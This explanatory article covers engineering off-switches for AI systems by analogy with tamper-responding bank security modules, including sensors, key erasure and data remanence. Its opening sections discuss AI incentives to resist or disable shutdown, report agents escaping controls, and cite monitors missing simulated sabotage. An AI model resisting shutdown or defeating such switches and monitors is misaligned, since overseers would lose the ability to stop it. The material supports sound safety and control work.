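# Designing off-switches that hold up against the system they are meant to stop

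## What an off-switch must withstand

An off-switch, or kill switch, is any mechanism meant to stop a system from running. It may act on a command, cut off a resource such as electricity, or let a permission to run expire. Most off-switches guard against accidents, but a few have to work while somebody is trying to defeat them. The engineers with the longest experience of that problem build control devices for weapons and computers that store banks' cryptographic keys. Many of their devices detect an intrusion and destroy what the intruder was trying to get.

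AI companies now face a similar problem. OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended controls in July 2026 and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that a strong AI system can't be stopped by pulling a single plug, because it runs across many computers at once.

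### Accidents and opponents

The red button on a factory machine is an emergency stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these buttons, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts and that averts or reduces danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. The danger comes from "the behaviour of persons or from an unexpected hazardous event". The requirements suit a situation in which nobody is trying to keep the machine running. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function. It must stay in effect until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. A worker should be able to press the button without having to think through the consequences.

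Engineers can judge a safety device by how often its parts fail. Suppose two independent safety switches are each out of order one day in a thousand. Both will be out of order by chance on one day in a million, which may be good enough. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, so it doesn't apply to an opponent who can disable both switches, because the opponent will do so on the same day.

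Machine-safety law has begun to account for deliberate attacks. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and a machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its safety software. Manufacturers must also prevent machines that learn from changing their own settings in ways that could create a hazard. The law treats these two risks separately, with the attacker as a third party and the machine's own changes as a source of error.

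### Why a system might avoid being stopped

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio address that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". The best-known reason to doubt that this would be easy is that staying on serves almost any simple goal a machine might have. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which it can't do if it is off. The argument doesn't assume that the machine fears death or is hostile to people, and Omohundro applied it to companies and bacteria as well.

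This is an argument about incentives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the incentive as a comparison between two policies, one that keeps operating and one that accepts interruption. Given everything that has happened so far (h), the system's criterion favours continuing when

V(continue | h) > V(stop | h),

where V is the value that the criterion assigns to a policy, with all its consequences and costs. The inequality often fails. The task may be complete, or another system may be ready to take over. And where it does hold, the system still needs some available action that affects the switch before the preference can matter.

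Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how training even such a machine could go wrong. If the system earns reward for steps towards being shut down, and comes to treat that reward as valuable in itself, it has an incentive to stay on and keep taking those steps.

The scope of the general argument that AI systems will resist shutdown is disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the argument in three steps: self-preservation helps an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue it, so they are likely to avoid shutdown. The move from the first step to the second is weak, because an agent may have several goals, and one of them may be respect for what people want, which resisting shutdown would damage. Thorstad adds that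 a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so anyone who predicts resistance in catastrophic situations must explain what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them. This is a fair objection to treating resistance as a near certainty, but it matters less to the designer of a switch, who can guard against resistance without first showing that it is likely, just as a bank buys a hardened module without first proving that a particular employee is a thief.

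A robot's objective can also give it an incentive to leave its off-switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to benefit a human but is unsure what the human values. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, which yields some benefit U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait, with the switch in working order. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the average payoff of either alternative.

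In an invented example, a robot puts a 60% chance on U = +10 and a 40% chance on U = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the bad case. If the robot is instead certain that U = +10, and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot now has an incentive to disable the switch. That incentive depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable it believes the human to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, where an off-switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea. A hardware off-switch is a precaution for cases where nobody has managed to design the incentive away.

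### Keys, signatures and a bank's module

Much of what follows depends on cryptography. A cryptographic key is a long secret number. An encryption method combines the key with a message to produce text that looks random, and anyone with the right key can recover the message. The method itself can be public. Anyone without the key has to guess it, and a common key length, 128 bits, allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

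A digital signature uses a matching pair of keys, one private and one public. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a short string of data from a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that string against the message. The check fails if somebody has altered even a single character or used a different private key. A computer can therefore act on a signed order without trusting the network that delivered it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that message. It does not by itself show when they signed it, so an order such as "run until Friday" has to contain its own date.

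Both tools reduce a large security problem to keeping a number, the key, secret. Banks give that job to a *hardware security module (HSM)*, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages keys and does cryptographic work with them. The module is designed to use a key on request without ever revealing it. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, traces the idea to the 1970s, when banks moved the keys for customers' PINs into separate computers in strong metal cases. They had concluded that ordinary operating systems would not protect the PINs, least of all from bank employees.

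In the early models, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. This happened every time a maintenance crew changed the batteries, and the bank's own custodians reloaded the keys after the crew had finished.

The box's metal case provides *tamper resistance*, meaning that opening or altering the device takes special effort. *Hardware Security Modules* (Smith, 2010) gives a stronger example, IBM's 4758 module, which had a resin coating so hard that it snapped drill bits. A seal across the lid would add *tamper evidence*, meaning that opening the box leaves traces an inspector can find. As Smith points out, the seal is useless unless someone trustworthy examines it.

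The lid switches provide *tamper detection* because they sense the intrusion as it happens. *Tamper response* is the automatic action that follows, here cutting power to the memory. This should erase the keys before a thief can read them, whereas a seal alone would only let the bank discover the theft the next morning.

The response is meant to achieve *zeroization*, the erasure of keys and other secrets. NIST's definition requires that no information about a key's value be recoverable afterwards. Cutting the power may not be enough, since memory chips can hold traces of their contents for a while.

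According to Smith, the specialists who design and break such products insist that nothing is tamper-proof, which is one reason the US government standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, has four levels of protection instead of a pass mark. Vendors still like to call these products tamper-proof.

### The five parts of an off-switch

ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output. For a switch that faces an opponent it helps to separate five parts:

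- the trigger, which is the event or decision that starts the stop
- the path that carries it
- the mechanism that acts
- the thing removed, which may be power, a key, a permission or the hardware itself
- the protection around the other four.

Two AI examples reported by Axios fit the same scheme. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid operating licence.

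| Off-switch | Trigger | Path | Mechanism | Thing removed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory emergency stop | A worker presses the button | Control circuit | Switch that disconnects the motors | Power | Shroud against accidental pressing |
| Early bank HSM | The lid opens | Wiring from the lid switches | Break in the supply circuit | Power to the memory, and with it the keys | Metal case |
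| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | An operator orders a halt | MuleSoft's software | Block on credentials | Permission | Software controls; the company says the order holds against evasion |
| Licensed AI chip (proposal) | The licence lapses | None for the stop; renewals need one | Authorization check on the chip | Permission, and with it computing power | Hardening, which CNAS considers still insufficient |

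An opponent has to defeat only one of the five. The trigger is easy to overlook because it often includes a person who must first learn that something is wrong. Thorstad's definition of a system that can be shut down covers the trigger separately, requiring that the system not try to prevent a shutdown request as well as that it stop when it receives one.

The trigger for an off-switch can be weak. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for sabotage by its models. Axios reported that when the monitors were tested on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, they missed 20 in every run and caught only 8 in every run. Testers had designed the attacks to be hard, so the figures do not give a detection rate for ordinary use. But even a perfect shutdown mechanism would not have stopped the attacks that no monitor noticed.

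An off-switch's effect also depends on what it removes. An agent without credentials cannot reach the services it was using, though the model behind it may still be running. Switching off one server stops whatever runs on it but not copies elsewhere. More drastically, some military devices destroy their memory chips with a small thermite charge, as Anderson describes.

### Fail-secure design and its price

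Any of these parts can fail without an attack, and the designer has to decide what happens then. In NIST's definition of *fail safe*, taken from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a failing system shuts down in a way that prevents damage to people, property or data, though security may suffer. Fail-secure design prioritizes security, even though damage may follow. If the power fails during a fire, a fail-safe electric door lock opens, which lets people out but may also let a burglar in, while a fail-secure lock stays shut. For an HSM or an off-switch, fail-secure means that a fault or an attack leaves the device unusable rather than open.

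An off-switch that waits for a stop command is not fail-secure with respect to its path, because cutting the wire keeps the command from arriving. A *dead man's switch* stops the system unless permission to run keeps being renewed, so cutting the wire stops the system. CNAS's operating licence would work this way. OpenAI's new procedure only partly reverses the default. Axios reported that when a monitor flags dangerous behaviour, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This relies on people following a rule, so it fails if nobody responds. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

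The drawback is that an error stops a system that should have run. Anderson describes a trade-off between false alarms and missed alarms, in which sensors that miss fewer attacks are also set off more often by vibration, electrical noise and cold. Cold is the worst of these. Attackers can use it to preserve the contents of memory, so the better modules have temperature alarms. But an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, and a module that destroys itself when frozen will not survive ordinary shipping. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Smith notes that after a false alarm the owner must go through a painstaking reinstallation or buy a new module, depending on the design.

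False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. If a data centre had 10,000 protected AI chips and each raised a false alarm once in ten years, it would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. False alarms in the early bank module were tolerable because its custodians kept the keys elsewhere and could reload them.

Stopping a machine can also cause harm. Machine designers distinguish between cutting the power immediately (category 0 in iTeh's summary of *Safety of machinery*) and a controlled stop that keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest (category 1). The Machinery Regulation also requires that machines not drop what they are holding when the power fails. Stopping an AI system that runs part of a hospital or a power grid would raise the same concern.

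### What the protection defends

A hardware security module (HSM) protects the key stored inside it from an outside attacker with tools. When it detects tampering, it destroys the key before the attacker can reach it. An off-switch for an AI system has to protect someone else's ability to turn the system off, and the possible attacker is the system itself, which runs on the protected hardware.

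## How an enclosure senses that it is being opened

An enclosure is the physical boundary around the protected parts of a device. Before an HSM can erase its keys, a circuit inside it has to measure something that changes when someone opens, cuts or drills that boundary. The lid switches on the early bank modules detected only whether the lid was closed. Later designs added sensors for other kinds of entry, which made the modules dependent on batteries and prone to false alarms.

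### From lid switches to membranes

A thief can cut through the side of a metal case without touching the lid, so the second generation of modules added photocells, which react to light coming through an opening, and tilt switches, which react when someone tips the box. Anderson's history of these products in *Tamper Resistance* identifies the difficult opponent as the maintenance engineer, who had a legitimate reason to open the case and could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

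By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core, so engineers no longer had to open the part that held the keys. The core contained the sensors, processor, key memory and alarm circuits. Makers potted it, meaning that they cast it in a solid block of hard, opaque resin such as epoxy. An attacker now had to cut or drill through the resin, and the guard who escorted the engineer into the computer room was supposed to notice. Anderson doubts that a guard on the minimum wage can tell which tools a specialist ought to be using. Potting also can't detect an attack by itself, and someone left alone with the block can get through it with patience.

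The most secure modules put a sensor in the resin. IBM's µABYSS system did this in the mid-1980s, with loops of nichrome wire about 0.08 mm thick wound loosely around the device inside the epoxy. A break in the wire erased the keys, but slow, careful work could expose the wires without breaking them. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used laboratory methods to expose the chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a login token, while the battery was still powering it. Anderson takes this as evidence that wires in epoxy won't keep a competent laboratory away from a live circuit.

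IBM's 4753, launched in 1991, instead had a membrane printed with a pattern of conductive ink. A tougher material of similar chemistry surrounded the membrane, so an attack on the outer material would probably break the membrane too. The 4758 improved on this with four overlapping zigzag conductors in a urethane sheet. The resin around the sheet was so chemically similar to it that an attacker cutting in would have trouble finding the conductors, let alone connecting to them.

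An aluminium shield inside the 4758's membrane blocked the processor's radio emissions, which can reveal keys. The order of the layers matters because a slot cut in the shield could act as an antenna, and an attacker had to cross the membrane before cutting one. Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, though they did find flaws in the banking software that ran on it.

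IBM's later modules kept the same basic construction. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the 4765's envelope as a flexible polymer sheet with conductive tracks on four layers. The tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart. The layout varies from one device to the next, so what an attacker learns by taking one module apart is less useful against another. This raises the marginal cost of attack, which is the cost of defeating one more device after the first.

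### What a mesh can miss

A monitoring circuit can easily recognize a severed track, because current stops flowing. Damage that leaves the current a way round is harder to recognize. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, calculate what happens if somebody short-circuits a patch 5 mm square in a mesh 100 mm square. The resistance of the whole track changes by about

(5 × 5) / (100 × 100) = 0.25%.

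Detecting a change that small requires a measurement with at least nine bits of precision, or about one part in 500, and a material whose resistance barely changes with temperature. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a simple monitor set to catch a 0.25% change in a copper mesh would also go off when the room warmed up.

One way around this is to measure more than a single resistance. Götte and Scheuermann's *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes a monitor they built on the principle that engineers use to find faults in long cables. The circuit sends a sharp pulse into the mesh and times the echoes (Hackaday, *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry*, 2026). An intact mesh produces a characteristic pattern of echoes, and damage adds an extra echo.

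The prototype's parts cost less than €10, and it resolves echoes to better than 200 picoseconds, roughly the time a pulse takes to travel 3 cm along a circuit-board track. In tests, it detected every instance of several kinds of advanced attack, including contact with a measuring probe. It also works with ordinary circuit boards, avoiding the need for specialist meshes, which are expensive and, according to Immler and colleagues, can leave a manufacturer dependent on a single supplier.

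### Cold, radiation and voltage

An attacker can also change the conditions around the enclosure without touching it. The better modules therefore have alarms for cold and for ionising radiation, which can burn data into memory. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) reports that IBM's documentation for the 4767 also lists voltage sensors. An abnormal supply voltage can make a processor malfunction in ways that help an attacker.

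These sensors can be the main difference between one security grade and the next. HP's Atalla module was on the US government's list of validated products at both level 3 and level 4 of FIPS 140. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erased its secrets when the temperature left a set range.

It is hard to choose the temperature range outside which an enclosure should assume it is under attack. IBM specifies the 4765 for operation between 10 and 35 °C, which suits an air-conditioned computer room, but the lower limit is far above the −40 °C of a cold aircraft hold. Military equipment has to work from −55 to +155 °C, according to *Tamper Resistance*, so its designers can't treat a cold night or a hot engine bay as a sign of attack.

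### What the battery costs

A battery powers the monitoring circuit whenever the main supply is off, so a thief cannot disable the mesh by unplugging the module. The battery also powers the key memory, which lets the alarm erase the keys by cutting power to that memory.

The manufacturer has to arm this system at the factory and keep it running for the rest of the product's life. The alarm is therefore active during shipping, when cold and vibration are often worse than at any time in service. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. The modules can't be stored for long, because if the battery runs flat, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure that the enclosure is intact. The batteries also add weight and upkeep. HP's module used two batteries on its carrier board and eight more on an expansion card.

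*The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) points out that a battery also limits how well the circuit can measure. Suppose a one-ampere-hour battery has to last ten years. The monitor can then draw about 11 microamperes on average. The precise measuring circuit that Immler and colleagues built for their enclosure draws 175 milliamperes, which would empty the same battery in under six hours. A battery-backed monitor therefore has to use a cruder check, but it can respond the moment someone breaks in, even if the device is switched off.

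### Covers that contain the key

Immler and colleagues designed a cover that needs no battery because the device derives its key from random manufacturing differences in the cover itself. A measurement of such differences that is used to derive a key is called a *physically unclonable function (PUF)*. The cover is a flexible circuit board 14 cm square, with two layers of 16 copper electrodes each that cross at 256 places. Each crossing has a small capacitance, or ability to store electric charge, that depends on the exact shape of the copper. Manufacturing never reproduces that shape perfectly.

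A circuit under the cover compares neighbouring electrode crossings in pairs and obtains 128 differences. At the factory, it turns these into a key, encrypts the device's secrets with it and discards the key. The circuit measures the cover again and rebuilds the key each time the device starts, so no key is stored while the power is off. If somebody drills through the cover while the device is off, the differences change and the circuit can't rebuild the key. While the device is running, the same electrodes serve as an ordinary alarm.

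This works only if covers differ from one another by much more than repeated measurements of the same cover do. Across 115 covers, the differences had a standard deviation of 29.58 femtofarads (quadrillionths of a farad). The noise in a single measurement was 1.7 femtofarads, a ratio of about 17. Averaging ten measurements raised the ratio to about 57.

The ratio determines how long a key the cover can supply. The circuit divides the range of possible values into intervals and records which interval each difference falls into. If the differences have spread σ and the intervals have width Δ, each difference supplies about

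H = log₂((σ/Δ) × √(2πe)) bits.

The intervals must be wide enough that noise rarely pushes a value into the next one. At room temperature, intervals 3.4 femtofarads wide kept such errors to about one in a thousand and yielded 5.2 bits per difference, or about 665 bits for the whole cover. To allow for temperatures from −20 to +60 °C, the researchers widened the intervals to about 6.6 femtofarads, which reduced the yield to about 4.2 bits per difference.

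They then drilled into several covers. The tracks and the gaps between them are 0.1 mm wide, so a hole 0.3 mm across always cuts at least one electrode in each layer. Without repairs, a hole this size changed at least 23 of the 128 differences enough to alter the key. On a cautious estimate, that destroys 80 bits, leaving an attacker about 10²⁴ possibilities to try. On one cover 47 values changed, and on another all but one did. A separate check for broken electrodes would have caught the holes anyway, and the researchers had to switch it off to study the rest of the design.

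The results were weaker when the researchers also tried to repair the damage. After a 5 mm hole and a repair, with several steps made easier for the attacker, 18 values were still wrong, a loss of 62 bits. After a 0.3 mm hole and a repair, only 8 were wrong. In both cases, the researchers no longer considered it computationally infeasible for an attacker who could read out the other measurements to guess the missing part. A second measurement, the capacitance of each crossing by itself, still changed enough to raise an alarm both times.

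Immler and colleagues conclude that the cover needs materials that are harder to repair. They aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and considered only holes of 0.3 mm or more. The temperature tests covered one circuit board and three covers, none of them in its final potted form.

Temperature turned out to be a bigger problem than those tests suggested. Immler and colleagues had reported that, after compensation, a representative group of values drifted by less than 1.7 femtofarads. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) analysed data from the same covers and found shifts of up to 20 femtofarads at 60 °C, about three times the width of an interval. Error correction can repair such shifts so the device still starts on a hot day. But drilling a hole also produces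 wrong values, and a code that corrects too many of them lets an attacker recover the key despite the hole.

Garb and colleagues borrow their solution from the theory of wiretapping, which deals with an eavesdropper who receives a noisier copy of a message than the intended recipient does. A suitable code mixes in enough randomness that the recipient can recover the message while the eavesdropper learns almost nothing. The researchers treat an intact cover as the recipient's channel and a drilled one as the eavesdropper's. In simulation, their code achieved a security level of 100 bits from a secret containing 306, so much of the cover's randomness goes into distinguishing the effects of weather from damage.

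### Filling the case with radio waves

A PUF cover suits a single circuit board. To protect a whole server, Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside its metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the signal that arrives. The system records a reference signal when the owner sets it up, and raises an alarm if a later signal differs by more than a threshold. At each frequency it compares the new strength H with the reference strength H₀ using

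d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²).

The result, d, is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. If one is twice the other, d is 0.2. The system then averages d over all frequencies. Using a ratio keeps the strong frequencies from drowning out changes at the weak ones.

A robot tested the system by lowering metal needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the radio could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. Detecting a needle in a working server was harder, because its fans move and its processors heat up and cool down. The researchers ran one for ten days, switching the load between idle and full about every three hours, while the robot inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm at 117 positions. They first had the system discard the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal use.

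With the threshold set so that no normal reading caused an alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions (97 to 99%). Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions (77 to 92%).

Those percentages apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The lid had 170 usable holes, and the researchers left out most of the others because the radio signal was weak there. Sensitivity also falls near the case walls. The measuring equipment sat outside the server, but in a product it would have to be inside to protect itself. Staat and colleagues tested only metal needles and did not reproduce the cold, humidity and shocks of shipping. The design also still needs a battery, because any loss of power has to count as a possible intrusion.

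The original design also assumed that an attacker could not predict how the signal would change. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who builds a copy of the computer, learns how a needle changes the signal, and transmits another signal to mask the change. The proposed countermeasure is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each can reflect waves in two ways, so the panel has 2⁶⁴ possible settings, and the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. In simulations of the masking attack, fewer than 10% of needles escaped detection at the frequencies where the panel had most effect.

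The panel also made it possible to use a narrower band of frequencies, which matters because radio regulations restrict wide ones. In tests on a desktop computer with a 0.3 mm needle inserted 20 mm deep at 250 positions, a 7 GHz band missed none of the needles. A 20 MHz band missed 77% with the panel at one fixed setting. Across 50 random settings it missed between 36% and 70%, and a setting that the researchers chose without any needle data was towards the lower end of that range. Even the best of these settings missed far more than the wide band, and the panel works over only about 1 GHz, so it can't simply be added to the wide-band design.

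### A mesh that moves

The inertial HSM of Götte and Scheuermann protects a device by spinning a mesh around it. The mesh can be coarse and cheap, because an attacker would have to work on it while it is moving. An accelerometer mounted on the mesh measures the outward acceleration

a = ω²r,

where ω is the speed of rotation and r is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and a distance of 10 cm, this is more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Slowing the mesh to half speed cuts the reading to a quarter, which any commercial accelerometer can detect. A person can tolerate about 20 g for a few seconds, so nobody could ride along with the mesh and work on it by hand. The attacker would need a robot.

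Everyday disturbances are small by comparison. Even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake shook the ground at about 0.3 g, and Götte and Scheuermann expect simple damping to prevent false alarms from vibration. With the operator's authorization, a technician can also stop the mesh and repair the device, which is impossible with potting. The mesh needs to sweep over each point only once per turn, so it can have gaps that let air through to cool hot processors such as AI accelerators.

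The main weak spot is the shaft, where the mesh hardly moves, and an opening there was left unprotected in the prototype. Power is another difficulty. The motor uses an estimated 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would keep it turning for about ten hours, and a two-day delivery would take five to ten such batteries. The evidence for the design is a working prototype and an analysis of the accelerometer as a brake sensor. There are no counts of detected and missed intrusions like those for the radio designs, so the reliability of the two approaches can't be compared yet.

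### Missed intrusions and false alarms

Each of these sensors needs a threshold, which sets the balance between missed intrusions and false alarms. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured this trade-off using a 20 MHz band, by switching on a fan inside their computer. For the first and third rows of each group below, they set the threshold just high enough that no reading taken without a needle caused an alarm.

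| Reflector setting | Fan | Threshold | False alarms (% of normal readings) | Missed needles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of 50) | Off | Set with fan off | 0 | 23.8 |
| Random (average of 50) | On | Set with fan off | 83.4 | 6.9 |
| Random (average of 50) | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0 | 77.0 |
| Chosen to cancel the fan | Off | Set with fan off | 0 | 24.8 |
| Chosen to cancel the fan | On | Set with fan off | 2.4 | 20.0 |
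| Chosen to cancel the fan | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0 | 22.8 |

With random settings and the fan running, the alarm either went off almost constantly or missed three out of four needles. Choosing a setting to cancel the fan's effect nearly eliminated the problem. Better sensing can therefore reduce both false alarms and missed detections, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

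The zeros in the table call for some caution because they result from how the researchers set the threshold. A device that erases its keys at the first alarm must meet a far stricter standard. At one reading per second, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would destroy the keys in less than a minute on average. If readings are independent, keeping the risk for one device to 0.1% a year would mean that no more than about one reading in 32 billion could cross the threshold. Averaging several readings helps but takes time. Staat and colleagues averaged ten, which takes 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 7 seconds with the cheap radios, though they had not tried to make either fast.

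Even a rate that low adds up across a large fleet. Suppose an operator has 100,000 enclosures, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. The operator will lose 100 devices a year on average. If there is one real attack a year and the sensors catch it, 100 of the 101 alarms will be false, and staff may come to treat the real one as another fault. Ten days of testing on one server, as in the radio experiment, can't establish a rate like this, because it would take about 1,000 device-years on average to observe even one false alarm.

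False alarms can also happen at the same time, which a yearly average doesn't show. A cold aircraft hold affects every module in the shipment, and a failed air conditioner affects every module in the room. An operator who keeps enough spares for 100 failures spread over a year may not have enough if all 100 happen in one afternoon.

An attacker could also cause such failures on purpose. Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio system would set off the alarm, so the attacker would gain nothing. That is true of a thief who wants the keys, but a saboteur who wants the device out of action would have succeeded without opening the case.

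## Erasing keys and destroying hardware when an alarm sounds

Once a reading crosses the alarm threshold, the device has to destroy its secrets before the intruder reaches them. People used to do this by hand. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* mentions naval codebooks weighted so that sailors could throw them overboard, and Russian code sheets printed on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. But surprise attacks often left no time, and enemies captured the keys, so designers made the destruction automatic. Some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case, and early electronic devices worked the same way.

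### From alarm to unreadable data

IBM's 4758, whose hardware Anderson's group never broke, has one of the best-documented responses to tampering. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes it from the designers' perspective. The module keeps its secrets in battery-backed static RAM, a type of memory that holds data only while it has power.

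When a sensor trips, the alarm circuit switches the memory's power connection to ground. It also isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current through them could keep the cells powered. The rest of the module goes into reset, so the processor can't execute instructions, and the working memory loses its contents too.

The module's flash memory survives all this. Flash keeps its contents without power, which makes it useful for programs and bulk data but hard to erase in an emergency. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, point out that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash, so anyone willing to wreck the module could read the data stored there. The designers therefore encrypted sensitive data in flash under a key kept in the battery-backed memory. When the alarm destroys that key, the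 data left in flash become unreadable.

A device can erase its key memory by overwriting it as well as by cutting the power. The security policy for IBM's 4770 module (IBM, 2023) describes a controller that overwrites the keys with zeros or random values. Overwriting doesn't rely on the old values fading, but the controller needs power and must work correctly until it finishes.

### Why designers erase one small key

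Overwriting a key is much faster than overwriting a whole drive. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, while an example drive in NIST's July 2025 draft guidelines on erasing storage holds 1,024 GB. At an assumed 500 MB per second, overwriting the key would take 64 billionths of a second, and overwriting the drive would take 34 minutes. A large AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, would take about as long to overwrite as the drive, since 500 billion weights at two bytes each take up 1,000 GB.

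Overwriting can also miss data. In NIST's example, users can reach only 900 GB of a drive, but the drive may have stored their data anywhere in its full 1,024 GB. Destroying the encryption key makes all the data unreadable at once. NIST calls this *cryptographic erase* and says it typically takes a fraction of a second.

Erasing the key may leave a readable copy of any data stored on the drive before encryption was turned on. The encrypted data also stay on the drive, so they are only as safe as the encryption, and a thief can keep them in the hope that someone finds a weakness.

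Most systems have many keys, arranged in a hierarchy in which some keys encrypt others. Suppose a data centre gives each of 1,000 customers a separate key and encrypts all 1,000 keys under one master key. It can make only one customer's data unreadable by destroying that customer's key, or make all the data unreadable by destroying the master key, even though the encrypted customer keys are still on the disk. The 4770 uses this structure. It keeps its permanent keys in flash, encrypted under a single key in a special memory that the module can erase quickly.

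The key that the alarm destroys may also be the one the device uses to prove its identity. Dyer and colleagues note that a 4758 might still run the same software after someone tampered with its memory chips and set off the erasure. It could no longer prove to other computers that it was a genuine module, but this has an effect only if those computers check.

Destroying a key also doesn't affect data that a computer has already decrypted. While an AI model is running, its weights are normally unencrypted in working memory. An off-switch that only erased the key to a disk would prevent the model from loading again, but it wouldn't stop a copy that was already running. This is why the 4758's response also clears the working memory and halts the processor.

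### Hardware and software responses

The 4758's processor could have erased the keys by running a program, but Dyer and colleagues rejected a software response as "unreliable and too slow". Unlike connecting a power pin to ground, running a program requires a working processor until the erasure is complete, and an intruder may already have damaged the processor or interfered with its power supply.

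IBM kept this separation in the 4770. After an alarm, only the hardware can start the erasure, without involving the firmware, the module's built-in software. Administrators can order some erasures through the firmware, so a fault or malicious change there could block those erasures but not the ones triggered by an alarm. To erase the module's permanent keys, administrators have to trigger the tamper response deliberately, which leaves the module inoperable. The same separation would matter for an AI off-switch, because the software on the protected hardware may belong to the system the switch is meant to stop.

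If the battery in one of Entrust's nShield modules fails or somebody removes it, however, the module erases its unprotected secrets only when it next receives mains power, according to the company's manual *Physical Security*. If the module's security processor doesn't start then, it never erases them. Entrust tells customers to look for a pattern of flashes that confirms the erasure, and to physically destroy the module if they don't see it.

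A fast hardware response like the 4758's needs a well-sealed package, which traps heat. Dyer and colleagues found that this limited how fast the components inside could run. AI accelerators give off far more heat than a bank's cryptographic module, so their designers would find this problem harder to solve.

### Data that outlast the power

Cutting the power starts the erasure, but the data take time to disappear. A bit in static RAM lasts until the electric charge that represents it has leaked away. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate the time as

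t ≈ C × ΔV / I,

where C is the capacitance of the memory cell, ΔV is the voltage it can lose before the bit becomes unreadable, and I is the leakage current. The leakage falls steeply as the chip gets colder, so cold makes the data last longer. Traces that remain after a power cut or an erasure are known as *remanence*.

Hoque and colleagues stored a picture in the memory of a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. At room temperature the picture began to degrade about 14 milliseconds after the power went off, and it had disappeared by 45 milliseconds. At −25 °C it was almost intact after 600 milliseconds. *Tamper Resistance* reports that chips from the 1980s kept data for several seconds below about −20 °C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

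Because of those early findings, many modules treat any temperature below −20 °C as an attack. *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (Skorobogatov, 2002) reports tests of eight chips made between 1987 and 2000, which showed that this threshold was no longer safe. Several chips kept data dangerously long above −20 °C, while others kept 80% of their bits for a minute only at −50 °C or colder.

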